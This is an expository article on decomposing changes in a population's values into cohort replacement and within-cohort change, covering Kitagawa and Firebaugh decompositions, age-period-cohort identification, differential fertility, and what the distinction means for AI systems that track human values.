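# Separating cohort replacement from persuasion when modeling how human values change

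## What can change when a population's values change

Social scientists usually describe a population's values by an average, such as the share of adults who approve of something or the mean score on a scale. The average can change because people change their minds, because they grow older, or because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. This last process is called cohort replacement, or generational turnover, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Sociologists and demographers have tried for nearly a century to separate these causes. This is difficult because an ordinary opinion poll records the average but not what caused it to change.

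In 1996, 27% of US adults told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages, and in 2022, 71% did. Support has since fallen to 65%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

Several different processes could produce the same rise. Opponents may have changed their minds after hearing arguments or meeting gay couples. People may have grown more accepting as they aged, though most would guess that aging has the opposite effect on this topic. Older opponents may have died while young supporters turned 18 and became eligible for the poll. Supporters may have moved into the country, or opponents out of it. The survey itself may also have changed while opinion stayed the same.

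It makes sense to first rule out changes in the survey as the cause. In 1996 Gallup asked about marriages "between homosexuals", and it now asks about same-sex couples. Gallup (2026) reports that in May 2006 it tried each wording on half of its sample. The newer wording drew 42% support and the older one 39%, a difference that chance could produce. Question order seems to have mattered more. In May 2004, when the marriage question followed others on gay and lesbian rights, support was 42%. In March and July of that year, when it didn't follow those questions, support was 33% and 32%. But the 1996 and 2022 polls both asked the other questions first, and neither the wording difference nor the order difference is close to the 44-point rise in support between those polls.

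A rough calculation shows that deaths and arrivals alone cannot explain the rise either. Everyone who reached adulthood after the 1996 poll was under 45 in May 2022. A generous assumption is that these newcomers made up half of all adults by then and that 80% of them approved, slightly more than the 78% Gallup found among 18-to-34-year-olds in 2026. For the national figure to reach 71%, 62% of the other half, who were already adults in 1996, would need to approve. If none of them had changed their minds, 62% of them would also have approved in 1996. Only 27% of all adults approved then, so this group could have made up at most 44% of them, and the other 56% would have to have died or emigrated within 26 years. Far fewer did, so a great many people must have changed their answers.

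### Age, period and cohort

Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015) points out that a person's age indicates both their place in the life cycle and their membership of a cohort. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. A difference like this, between groups measured at one date, is a cross-sectional gap. On its own, it doesn't indicate whether today's young adults will still support same-sex marriage when they are 60.

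An age effect is the change in a person's values caused by growing older. A familiar example is the belief that people become more conservative as they age. *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, an analysis of survey data from 1972 to 2024, offers little support for this belief. With the mix of birth years held constant, conservatism fell by 4.6 percentage points. Aging could still have made people more conservative if conditions during those years shifted everyone in the liberal direction by a larger amount.

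A period effect is a change over time that affects people of all ages at once. Pew Research Center gives the example of the Watergate scandal, which reduced trust in government in every age group. Period effects can also be gradual, which makes them easy to mistake for generational turnover. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, a methods paper on this kind of analysis, includes the slow accumulation of public health improvements as a period effect.

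A cohort effect is the lasting influence of when people were born and raised. Attitudes to premarital sex seem to show one. In the General Social Survey (GSS), a study of American adults that began in 1972, more than 70% of people born in 1900 called premarital sex always or almost always wrong, compared with about 10% of people born in the 2000s. *Sexual morality*, the analysis that reports these estimates, finds that the period effect moved opinion by only about 8 points from peak to trough. But its model has no separate term for age, so any effect of growing older is included in the cohort or period estimates.

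An observed change in a population's average values can be divided into within-cohort change and cohort replacement, whatever mix of age, period and cohort effects caused it. Within-cohort change is the change in the average of the same birth cohort between two dates, such as how much the average view of Americans born in the 1950s changed from 1996 to 2022. Cohort replacement is the change in the whole population's average that comes from older cohorts dying and younger ones entering. Replacement can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind, but only if the newcomers' views differ from those of the people they replace. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* splits replacement into a growing number of people born after a certain date and some further cause that makes them differ persistently from people born earlier.

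Real trends mix the two parts. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used the GSS question on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share of Americans answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Their calculation, which multiplies yearly trends by the time and the birth years covered, puts about 27 points of this down to within-cohort change and about 17 to replacement. From 1973 to 1991 opinion hardly moved, and yet replacement was adding 4.8 points while within-cohort change took away 4.6. (The parts do not add up exactly to the total, because straight lines fit a bumpy series only roughly.)

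The change within those cohorts before 1991 can be interpreted in two ways. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe people who became less accepting as they aged. *Sexual morality*, using the same survey, treats the growing opposition in those years as a period effect. Surveying more people would not settle the matter, because the survey year and birth year determine a person's age. This is an identification problem, which means that a quantity cannot be recovered from a type of data, however large the sample.

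### Mannheim and Ryder

The explanation of why cohorts should differ goes back to the sociologist Karl Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928), which imagines a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows it. In real societies, new members keep arriving and old ones keep leaving. Each generation takes part in only a limited stretch of history, so people must continually pass the culture on. Newcomers encounter it without their elders' history and take it up differently, which Mannheim called "fresh contact."

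Mannheim also held that early impressions settle into a natural view of the world, and that later experience gets its meaning from them, even for someone who spends a lifetime rejecting what he learned as a child. An event can therefore affect a whole population and still affect children differently from adults. The Great Depression lasted a full decade, and Historical Statistics of the United States' *Cohorts* (2006) treats it as a matter for period analysis because it struck the whole economy. But it could shape a child's first view of the world, whereas a forty-year-old already had many earlier experiences through which to interpret it. Mannheim rejected the assumption that the young are always more progressive, pointing to German student associations of his day that were less progressive than the old liberals.

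The demographer Norman Ryder turned these ideas into a program of research. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, by Ryder (1985), first published in 1965, describes a "demographic metabolism" through which a society outlives its members. The new cohorts that arrive each year can threaten a society's stability, but they also give it a chance to transform itself. According to *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, by Fosse and Winship (2023), Ryder's crucial insight was that a population can change without any individual in it changing. Fosse and Winship also show that looking only at changes within cohorts, or only at differences between them, can mislead. In the GSS, Americans' attachment to a political party strengthens as a cohort ages but weakens from each cohort to the next. Lutz (2013), in *Demographic Metabolism*, later built on Ryder's metaphor to develop a predictive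 theory for characteristics that change over a life or between generations.

### What counts as persuasion

Within-cohort change is a shift in a cohort's average. Persuasion is much narrower. It is a lasting change in a person's values caused by reasons, evidence or testimony that the person weighed. For example, a man opposes same-sex marriage until his niece describes how a hospital kept her from her partner's bedside. He thinks about her account for some weeks, decides that he was wrong, and keeps his new view.

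Manipulation bypasses a person's weighing of reasons, for example through invented statistics or a message timed for a moment of fear. A view acquired this way may last just as long as one reached by weighing reasons, and the two look identical on a questionnaire. A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the person would keep the view after learning how she acquired it, but pollsters do not ask that.

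Conformity means taking up a view, or merely reporting it, because other people hold it. Kranjac and Wagmiller discuss three reasons why Americans may have changed their answers about same-sex relationships, and only some of them involve conformity. More people came to know someone openly gay, whose testimony could inform their views. Legalization marked a new norm that stigmatized anti-gay beliefs, and a norm can lead people to agree without weighing the reasons. Public debate also shifted from religion and morality to civil rights, which gave some people a new reason to change their minds and perhaps only shifted others' attention. The trends are consistent with all three explanations, and Kranjac and Wagmiller do not claim to know which one caused the change.

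Support that rests on conformity rather than conviction should reverse when the norm does. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programs in these years. Cohort replacement is far too slow to explain such a drop, and the speed of the drop suggests that a good part of the earlier support was not settled conviction. However, people choose their party, and a supporter of same-sex marriage who stops calling herself a Republican lowers the Republican figure without changing her mind.

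Early upbringing differs from persuasion because the child has no earlier view to revise. Mannheim thought that the young absorb most of a culture automatically, and learn less of it through deliberate teaching. Persuasion in one generation can still shape upbringing in the next. If arguments persuade a couple in 1995 and their daughter grows up taking the conclusion for granted, the parents' change counts as within-cohort change, and the daughter's view counts, years later, as cohort replacement.

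A person's answers can also change and then change back. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) calls it "vacillation" when a person crosses the midpoint of an agree–disagree scale more than once, and "real change" when they cross it and stay across. Two models of adult opinion differ on how common each is. In the settled dispositions model, adults' answers vary around a fixed personal baseline formed early in life. In the active updating model, adults change their attitudes durably in response to new information and experience. Vaisey favors settled dispositions for most topics, and attributes about 85% of the change in American attitudes toward interracial marriage to cohort replacement. He allows that heavy public attention may override this pattern, as with gay rights.

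### Two kinds of survey

Most of the evidence on long trends comes from repeated cross-sections, in which researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. One example is the GSS, from which Kranjac and Wagmiller drew 39,772 respondents over 45 years. With such data, an analyst can compare 25-year-olds now with 25-year-olds in 1980, the comparison Pew Research Center requires before it will discuss generations. An analyst can also follow a cohort as a group, but not its individual members, because the people born in 1950 who answered in 1990 are not the ones who answered in 2010. If a tenth of a cohort moved one way and a tenth moved equally far the other way, the cohort's average would not change.

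In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people several times, so they can see whose answers changed and whose later changed back. But panels cover a short period. The GSS panels that Vaisey used had three interviews over four years, with roughly 900 to 1,500 people on each of 183 questions. A panel that recruits nobody after the first interview also gains no new cohorts, so researchers can't use it to observe cohort replacement.

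Both designs depend on the survey staying the same, which it rarely does. The GSS response rate fell from 82.4% in 1993 to 61.3% in 2016, and NORC, which runs the survey, has since added new ways to collect answers while trying to keep the results comparable with earlier years. Pew Research Center found that on many topics people answer differently by telephone than online, and it stopped using most of its older telephone surveys to compare generations.

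### Why the route matters for AI

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, how a population's values changed affects how a system should respond. A value-tracking system is an AI system or method meant to estimate human values as they change and adjust its behavior to them. It would adjust to a rise from 27% to 71% whatever the cause. If people changed their minds, it would be following the people it already served, but if the population's membership changed, it would be following different people, and nobody who held the old view would have given it up. Whether it should follow them depends on what makes a value change legitimate, meaning that it came about in a way that gives others reason to respect its result. Persuasion clearly has a claim to legitimacy and manipulation does not, but replacement is harder to classify. The cause also matters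 for forecasts, since replacement continues for decades at a fairly steady pace if cohorts keep their differences, whereas opinions people hold out of conformity can change direction within one presidential term. Current language models are weak at the more basic task of registering change at all. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on survey results from 72 countries and found that they could often predict a country's attitudes at one date but did not reliably capture the change between two.

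The order of these problems follows from how they depend on each other. An analyst first measures how much of a change cohort replacement accounts for, then faces the identification problem, which limits what the analyst can conclude about causes from that measurement. Panel data come next, to find out whether individuals changed permanently. The analyst can then test the common practice of predicting a population's future values from present gaps between groups. One such prediction is that a richer country will be more accepting, based on Gallup's 2026 poll, in which 75% of adults with household incomes of $100,000 or more supported same-sex marriage, compared with 64% of those under $50,000. Deciding what a value-tracking system should follow comes last because it requires all of these answers and a moral judgment.

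## How to measure the share of change due to cohort replacement

Two surveys are enough to divide a change in average values into within-cohort change and cohort replacement, if both used the same question, sampled the same kind of population, and recorded when each person was born.

The analyst first groups the respondents of both surveys by year of birth, often in five-year bands, then calculates each cohort's share of the adult population and its average answer at each date. Multiplying each cohort's share by its average and adding up the results gives the population's average. That average can change only if some cohort's average or the shares change. A cohort that has died out has a share of zero.

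Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, gives the full formula. Let s be a cohort's share of the population and y its average, with 1 for the earlier date and 2 for the later one. The total change is then exactly W + C + R:

- W (within-cohort change) = Σ s₁ × (y₂ − y₁), summed over the cohorts present at both dates.
- C (change in the cohort mix) = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × y₁ over the cohorts present at both dates, plus Σ s₂ × y₂ over the cohorts that have entered, minus Σ s₁ × y₁ over the cohorts that have left.
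- R (interaction) = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (y₂ − y₁), over the cohorts present at both dates.

In an invented example, the population at the first date consists of three cohorts of equal size, A, B and C, with A the oldest. Twenty years later, A has died and a new cohort, D, has grown up.

| Cohort | Share, first date | Approval, first date | Share, 20 years later | Approval, 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
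| A | 1/3 | 20% | – | – |
| B | 1/3 | 30% | 1/3 | 35% |
| C | 1/3 | 40% | 1/3 | 45% |
| D | – | – | 1/3 | 55% |
| All | 1 | 30% | 1 | 45% |

B and C each rose by 5 points and each makes up a third of the population, so together they contribute 3.3 points. Adding D contributes a third of 55, or 18.3 points, and losing A subtracts a third of 20, or 6.7 points, so replacement contributes 11.7 points. B and C kept the same shares of the population, so the interaction is zero. Of the 15-point rise, 22% happened within cohorts and 78% came from replacement. As a check, if B and C had stayed at 30% and 40%, the population would have ended at 41.7%, which is 11.7 points above where it began.

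Demographers used this kind of arithmetic long before anyone applied it to opinions. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two cities, into a part due to different rates within each age group and a part due to a different mix of ages. Her best-known version has no interaction term. It weights each group's change in rate by the average of the group's two shares, and each change in share by the average of its two rates, which gives half of the interaction to each part. But Kitagawa's formula compares the same groups on both sides, and nobody could survey cohort D at the first date or cohort A at the second. Keskintürk's version therefore needs separate terms for entry and exit, which he adapts from research on cultural evolution by Bret Beheim and colleagues. The latest of that work, by Oleg Sobchuk and Beheim in 2025, concerns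 change in literature.

### Firebaugh's linear version

In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a shortcut that many later studies use. The analyst pools all the surveys and regresses the attitude on survey year and birth year. The slope on survey year estimates how much the attitude changes per calendar year among people with the same birth year. Multiplying it by the number of years covered gives within-cohort change. The slope on birth year estimates the difference in attitude between people born one year apart and surveyed at the same time. Multiplying it by the change in the population's mean birth year gives the change due to cohort replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller chose this method for their study of attitudes to same-sex relationships because it uses exact birth years, which loses less information than using broad cohort bands.

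The shortcut gives a different answer for the invented population. If each cohort covers 20 birth years, approval rises by 0.25 points per survey year and 0.5 points per birth year, and these two slopes fit all six figures in the table perfectly. The survey year and the mean birth year both increase by 20, so multiplying each slope by 20 gives 5 points of change within cohorts and 10 from replacement, instead of 3.3 and 11.7.

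Both calculations are correct. Firebaugh's version applies the trend of a quarter point a year to the whole population, including A while its members were alive and D once its members had grown up. The two-date formula counts only the changes in B and C, who are two-thirds of the population, because only they were surveyed at both dates. Adding surveys in between narrows the gap. If people die and come of age continuously and the same straight-line pattern holds throughout, adding up two ten-year steps gives 4.2 points of change within cohorts, and adding up twenty one-year steps gives 4.9. When surveys are far apart, the two-date formula therefore attributes some within-cohort change to replacement. A published share due to replacement is hard to interpret without knowing the formula used and the time between surveys.

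Rodgers (1990) soon criticized the linear method in *Interpreting the components of time trends*, disputing what its components mean, and Firebaugh replied. Algebra that Fosse and Winship set out much later shows the problem. If age, period and cohort all have linear effects, the slope on survey year is the age effect plus the period effect, and the slope on birth year is the cohort effect minus the age effect. The age effect therefore enters both components, with opposite signs. If an attitude depended only on age, with approval falling half a point per year of age, average approval would stay constant in a population with a steady mix of ages. Yet over twenty years the method would attribute −10 points to change within cohorts and +10 to replacement.

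Firebaugh holds that birth year is a formal variable, which shows whether change takes place through replacement or conversion but is not a social force that acts on attitudes. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* reports and adopts this view. The view seems right as a defense of the arithmetic. In the aging example, the cohorts really do lose 10 points, and the newcomers really do approve more than the people who die. But Firebaugh's view gives no grounds for expecting the newcomers to keep approving as they age. Fosse and Winship advise against regressing on survey year and birth year in cohort analysis, because the birth-year slope compares people of different ages at one date instead of successive cohorts over time. This is a serious defect when describing how generations differ, but not when splitting a trend, since the people who die and the people who come of age also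 differ in age. Fosse's *Dissecting the Lexis Table* places the exchange between Rodgers and Firebaugh in a methods literature that remains unsettled. Rival explanations can fit the same table of results, which is a problem for any method that relies on repeated cross-sections.

### Choices that move the result

B and C kept their shares in this example, so the choice of weights made no difference. If D were instead a large cohort, and the later population were 20% B, 30% C and 50% D with the same approval rates as before, the average would rise by 18 points, to 48%. Weighting the changes in B and C by their earlier shares gives 3.3 points of within-cohort change, and weighting by their later shares gives 2.5. The difference is the interaction term, −0.8 points, and Kitagawa's averaging would put within-cohort change halfway, at 2.9. The choice of base year matters little here, but it matters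 more when cohorts' views and sizes both change a lot, which is more likely over long intervals. A careful analyst reports the interaction separately or shows the result under both sets of weights.

Straight lines work less well when a trend bends. For 2002 to 2018, Kranjac and Wagmiller's two components add up to 29.2 points, although approval rose by only 26.6. To handle bends in the trend, they divided 45 years into three periods and fitted separate slopes to each, but they admit that any cut points are arbitrary. Curved age patterns are harder to correct for. In Fosse and Winship's data, party attachment stops growing at about age 65 and then declines, and omitting this curve from the regression biases both slopes.

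The estimated share also depends on how researchers code the answers. When Kranjac and Wagmiller counted only "not wrong at all" as acceptance, replacement accounted for 37% of the total change. When they used all four answer categories as a scale, it accounted for 45%.

When a cohort spans 20 birth years, its older members die first, so its average can drift toward the views of its younger members without anyone changing their mind. Narrower cohorts avoid this but may contain very few respondents. In Keskintürk's GSS data for the early 1970s, the cohort born in 1880–84 consists of five respondents, all of whom favored laws against interracial marriage.

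A survey's minimum age affects whether changes in early adulthood count as within-cohort change or cohort replacement. If people tend to become more accepting between 18 and 25, a survey of everyone over 18 will record this as within-cohort change. In a survey that starts at 25, these people enter the sample after they have changed, so the same shift will count as replacement.

The method also assumes that a cohort stays the same group of people apart from random losses. Keskintürk states that, within a cohort, migration, death and willingness to answer surveys must not depend on the attitude in question. Immigration can easily break this condition. If immigrants made up a tenth of cohort C's later members and 90% of them approved, approval in cohort C would rise from 40% to 45% without anyone changing their mind.

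Deaths can have the same effect. Suppose 30% of cohort B dies over the twenty years, and the opponents' risk of dying is a fifth higher than the supporters'. Deaths alone would raise B's approval from 30% to 31.6%, about a third of its 5-point rise. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, found a higher risk of death among Americans who opposed same-sex marriage, but not among those who opposed abortion. They judged the difference too small to offset the effects of family size, which are only 3 or 4 points. Their finding is reassuring for changes as large as the one in attitudes to same-sex relationships, but less so for a within-cohort estimate of a point or two.

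### Replacement is steady and within-cohort change is not

Firebaugh used the GSS to split the trend in American attitudes to gender roles from 1972 to 1988 into cohort replacement and change within cohorts, and found that both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. The contribution of replacement was steady, whereas that of change within cohorts was erratic from one survey to the next. Some of that unevenness may be sampling error, which affects a cohort's measured average much more than it affects who dies and who comes of age. In *The End of the Gender Revolution*, Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011) found that cohort replacement explains about half of the rise in egalitarian attitudes between 1974 and 1994, but that cohort differences do not account well for the stall that followed. A forecaster in 1994 who had extended only the replacement part would have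 predicted a continuing rise.

The same contrast appears in Kranjac and Wagmiller's results, here in percentage points:

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |

The periods differ in length, so yearly rates make a fairer comparison. Replacement added about 0.3 points a year in the earliest period and 0.5 in the latest. Within-cohort change went from −0.3 points a year to +1.3. Almost all of the acceleration in American acceptance of same-sex relationships therefore came from change within cohorts that were already adult. The series stops in 2018, before approval began to fall.

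Keskintürk's worked example tracks the share of GSS respondents who favored laws against interracial marriage, in five-year steps. That share fell from 36.7% in the early 1970s to 16.4% in the early 1990s. Summed over the four steps, the changing mix of cohorts accounts for 11.4 points of the decline and change within cohorts for 9.1, with an interaction of 0.2 points in the other direction. The split varied widely between steps. The cohort mix accounted for nearly the whole drop between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, while within-cohort change accounted for most of the drop between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. Replacement's share over the two decades, 56%, is well below the 85% that Vaisey gives for American attitudes toward interracial marriage. Such percentages depend so much on question, dates and method that they can rarely be compared without recalculation.

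Older people contribute to the change within cohorts. In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to decompose trends in attitudes toward historically subordinate groups, civil liberties and privacy, separately for cohorts at different stages of life. Cohorts aged 60 and over changed significantly, frequently by more than cohorts aged 18 to 39, and most often toward greater tolerance. A forecaster who assumes that older people's views don't change will overstate the role of replacement on these topics.

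### Which topics change through replacement

One explanation for these differences between topics is that people revise their views on subjects they can easily talk about. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, tested this explanation on 56 World Values Survey questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They recruited 802 people online in those countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the most difficult topics in most countries.

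For every question in every country, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey then fitted two models. One predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and the other also gives each cohort its own straight-line trend over time. Their measure, tau, is the variance explained by the first model divided by the variance explained by the second. If tau is close to 1, adding trends within cohorts explains almost nothing more.

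The ratio was higher for harder topics. Tau was about 0.15 higher for each standard deviation of difficulty, in both Mexico and Sweden. Overall, answers on difficult topics did not clearly change more than answers on easy ones, and answers to most of the 56 questions hardly changed in four decades. Large changes within cohorts were mostly about child-rearing and confidence in institutions, such as the Argentine courts around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship.

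A high tau shows that cohorts differ from each other by much more than each of them has moved. That is a reason to expect replacement to matter, but tau doesn't measure the share of a past change that replacement produced, although it is easy to misread it that way. In the invented population, with equal samples at the two dates, tau is 0.97, even though between 22% and 33% of the rise took place within cohorts, depending on the formula. Tau is this high because the 35-point gap between cohorts A and D contributes far more to the variance among individuals than the 5-point changes in B and C.

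This helps to reconcile results that seem to conflict. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey conclude that change in views on homosexuality comes mostly from differences between cohorts, while Kranjac and Wagmiller found that more of the change occurred within cohorts. But tau on this question is only about 0.67 for the United States, and Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey take this to mean that change within cohorts played a considerable role there.

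They suggest two reasons why the difficulty of discussing a topic might matter. People may treat their views on such topics as central to their outlook and refuse to reconsider them, or they may seldom learn what others think because nobody raises the subject. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difficulty ratings are also recent, while the attitude data go back to 1981, when homosexuality in particular may have been much harder to discuss. The finding is best taken as a modest tendency across topics, too weak to show how views on any particular one will change.

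### Who is born, and not only when

The calculations so far take each new cohort's average as given, but that average depends partly on who makes up the cohort. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* gives an example. Between 1972 and 1996, the share of GSS respondents whose mothers had worked after marriage rose by 22.4 points. At any date, these respondents were about 12 points more favorable to women's employment than others. Multiplying the two gives 2.8 points, or 17% of the 16.6-point rise in approval of women's employment over those years.

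Together, such differences can account for much of what looks like a generational divide. Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimate of the change due to replacement fell by 46% when they held constant the population's mix of race, education, region, family structure, religious attendance and political views. Their estimate of within-cohort change hardly moved. Political views and religious attendance are close to being values themselves, so adjusting for them removes some of the change being studied. *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, which used data from 45,125 GSS respondents from 1977 to 2016, found that changes in individual characteristics account for almost 78% of the differences between cohorts in gender attitudes but only 32% of the change over time.

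Larger families also contribute more people to the next cohort. Suppose half of all families have one child and half have three. Three-quarters of the children then come from the larger families. If 30% of only children and 50% of children with siblings grow up to oppose some policy, opposition in the new generation will be 45%. If each family counted equally, it would be 40%. This 5-point difference is the effect of differential fertility, meaning that some kinds of people have more children than others.

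Vogl and Freese measured this effect for the United States with GSS interviews of about 12,000 adults over 25, conducted between 2004 and 2018. They weighted each respondent by one divided by the number of children in the family the respondent grew up in, so that every family counts equally. If ηₖ is the share of adults from families with k children, the reweighted share is (ηₖ/k) / Σ(ηⱼ/j). To calculate the effect, they multiplied the difference between the two shares for each family size by the level of opposition in that group, then summed the results.

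Actual opposition to legal abortion for any reason averaged 57%, compared with 53% after reweighting. Actual opposition to same-sex marriage averaged 41%, compared with 38% after reweighting. By 2018, opposition to same-sex marriage had fallen to 25%. Vogl and Freese put the number of opponents that year at 54.8 million and estimated that there would have been 7.9 million fewer without the link between family size and attitude.

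Opposition to same-sex marriage fell by 33 points in those fourteen years, although the title of their study could suggest that American society was becoming more conservative on these questions. Differential fertility made the fall slightly smaller. Its effect held roughly steady while opposition shrank, so it accounts for a growing share of the opposition that remains. More religious and less educated parents have larger families, and these two traits explain most of the pattern. Vogl and Freese don't argue that having siblings makes people conservative. The reweighting also can't show what would happen if all families were the same size, since parents with fewer children might raise them differently.

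The effect barely shows up in an ordinary decomposition because it operates mainly within cohorts. Vogl and Freese found that it raised the number of opponents of same-sex marriage in 2018 by 17% overall, and by 15% when they counted only the reweighting within birth cohorts. In the invented population, support in cohort D might have been 58% instead of 55% if the parents of future supporters had had as many children as the parents of future opponents.

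The same pattern appears outside the United States. Fieder and Huber, in *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, used one survey of 66,188 people in 15 European countries and another of 121,248 people in 12. In most of the 15 countries, people with more conservative attitudes had more children and grandchildren. The effect on later opinion depends on how many of those children keep their parents' views. Arguments or events that change views in all families at once, as they did over same-sex marriage, can easily outweigh this effect.

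### Persuasion in both parts of the split

The within-cohort part is often called "conversion" or "individual change", but both names are too specific. The formula would give the same 3.3 points for B and C together whether their members weighed an argument, conformed, grew older or were joined by immigrants.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so persuasion in B may have been far greater than 5 points, or there may have been none at all.

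The replacement part can also include persuasion. Some members of D will have shared their parents' disapproval at first and dropped it at 15 or 16, after listening to a classmate or reading something that troubled them. They were persuaded, but before anyone could survey them as adults. If such changes of mind raised D's approval from 45% to 55%, they added 3.3 points to the population's average, as much as B and C contributed, and the calculation counts all of it as replacement.

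## Why surveys cannot separate age, period and cohort effects without added assumptions

In the invented population of cohorts A to D, replacement accounted for 78% of the rise in approval under the two-date formula. That figure is correct, but it doesn't explain why D approves more than A did. The conditions D's members grew up in may have had a lasting effect on their views, or they may approve because they are young and stop approving later. More interviews would not settle this, because birth year equals survey year minus age, so people of the same age who answer the same survey always belong to the same cohort.

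### Three slopes and two equations

Suppose that each influence follows a straight line. Growing older by one step changes approval by α, one step of calendar time changes everyone's approval by π, and being born one step later changes it by γ. With a baseline μ:

approval = μ + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

Survey year is age plus birth year. Substituting this gives:

approval = μ + (α + π) × age + (γ + π) × birth year

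Surveys can identify only two independent combinations of the linear age, period and cohort effects (α, π and γ). The first, α + π, is the change within a cohort as its members age from one survey date to the next. The second, γ + π, is the difference between successive cohorts at the same age, and it includes π because the later cohort reaches that age at a later date. Subtracting the first from the second gives γ − α, the gap between neighboring cohorts in a single survey. Even with perfect data on everyone who ever lived, an analyst could calculate these sums and differences but not α, π or γ.

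Following Rodgers, Fosse and Winship (2019) make the same point another way in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*. For any set of slopes that fits the data, we can add any number v to the age slope α and the cohort slope γ and subtract v from the period slope π. Each prediction changes by v × (age + birth year − survey year), which is zero, so the new slopes fit exactly as well as the old ones.

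In the invented population, B and C each rose by 5 points in a 20-year step, so α + π = 5. At the same age, D's approval was 55% and C's was 40%, so γ + π = 15. Neighboring cohorts differ by 10 points in both surveys, so γ − α = 10. The table shows three sets of slopes that satisfy these equations, with the average approval each implies after another 20 years.

| Reading | α (age) | π (period) | γ (cohort) | Next average if everything continues | Next average if the period push stops |
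|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | 5 | 10 | 60% | 55% |
| Some of each | −5 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 50% |
| No cohort effect | −10 | 15 | 0 | 60% | 45% |

If every trend continues in a straight line, the forecast is 60% whichever reading is true. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that this holds generally, so a forecaster who only extends straight lines can ignore the identification problem. The readings give different forecasts once the forecaster expects one of the influences to end.

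Suppose the period effect stops, perhaps because a long public campaign has ended, while any age and cohort effects continue as before. If there is no age effect, C and D stay at 45% and 55%, a new cohort E enters at 65%, and the average rises to 55%. If there is no cohort effect, aging lowers C to 35% and D to 45%, E enters at 55% as D did, and the average stays at 45%. The same two surveys are therefore consistent with either a further rise of 10 points or no further rise.

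The readings also differ in how they explain the past rise. The mix of ages was the same at both dates, so aging could not have changed the population's average, and the 15-point rise must equal π + γ. Depending on the reading, cohort effects contributed 10 points, 5 points or none. The two-date formula assigns 11.7 points to replacement in every case, even when there is no cohort effect. In that case, D's members approve more than A's did partly because they are much younger and partly because of the period effect. Approval in B and C rose by only 5 points because aging offset most of the 15-point period effect.

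### One survey is not enough to show a trend

A single survey reveals even less. The first survey alone would show approval of 20% in A, 30% in B and 40% in C. If approval falls 10 points with every 20 years of age and nothing else changes, then by the next survey B will be at 20% and C at 30%, D will arrive at 40%, and the average will still be 30%. If the cohorts differ permanently and nobody changes, B will stay at 30% and C at 40%, D will arrive at 50%, and the average will rise to 40%. A period effect could raise or lower both forecasts, and one survey contains no information about it.

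Following the same people doesn't solve this problem either. A panel removes differences between cohorts, but its members grow a year older with each calendar year, so their average change is again α + π. The psychologist Julia Rohrer demonstrates this in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) with simulated data. She sets the true effects so that the outcome rises by 0.4 points per year of age, falls by 0.3 per calendar year and rises by 0.5 per birth year. Following each cohort over time shows a rise of 0.1 points a year, while comparing people of different ages at one date shows a fall of 0.1 per year of age. Both figures are far from the true aging effect of 0.4, and the second has the wrong sign.

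### What surveys can settle

The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Suppose approval jumps in one year and drops back the next. The jump appears in every cohort at once, at a different age in each, so it can't be an effect of age. It can't be a lasting difference in one cohort either, because that would raise the cohort's approval in every survey. Rohrer uses such a peak to explain why analysts can identify departures from a straight line even though they cannot identify the line itself.

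In American opinion on same-sex relationships, the decline within cohorts before 1991 is consistent with either an age effect or a period effect. Change within cohorts went from about −0.3 points a year in 1973–1991 to about +1.3 in 2002–2018. If a year of aging had the same effect in both periods, the yearly period effect must have increased by about 1.6 points, whatever its initial level, so the data are enough to show that the reversal was a period effect.

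A bend shows only how a pattern departs from a straight line whose slope is unknown. Rohrer gives the example of a U-shaped age pattern. It stays a U if the line is flat, but it becomes a rise that speeds up if the line slopes upward steeply enough, or a fall that slows down if the line slopes downward steeply enough. Reporting a midlife low point in an attitude therefore requires an assumption about the slope.

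The bends are also identifiable only if age, period and cohort do not interact, meaning that a year of aging or a public event has the same effect on everyone. Mannheim disagreed, arguing that an event affects a child differently from an adult. Fosse and Winship point out that each interaction added to the model makes one more quantity unidentifiable, and almost all published work leaves interactions out. For values, the assumption of no interactions is probably false to some degree.

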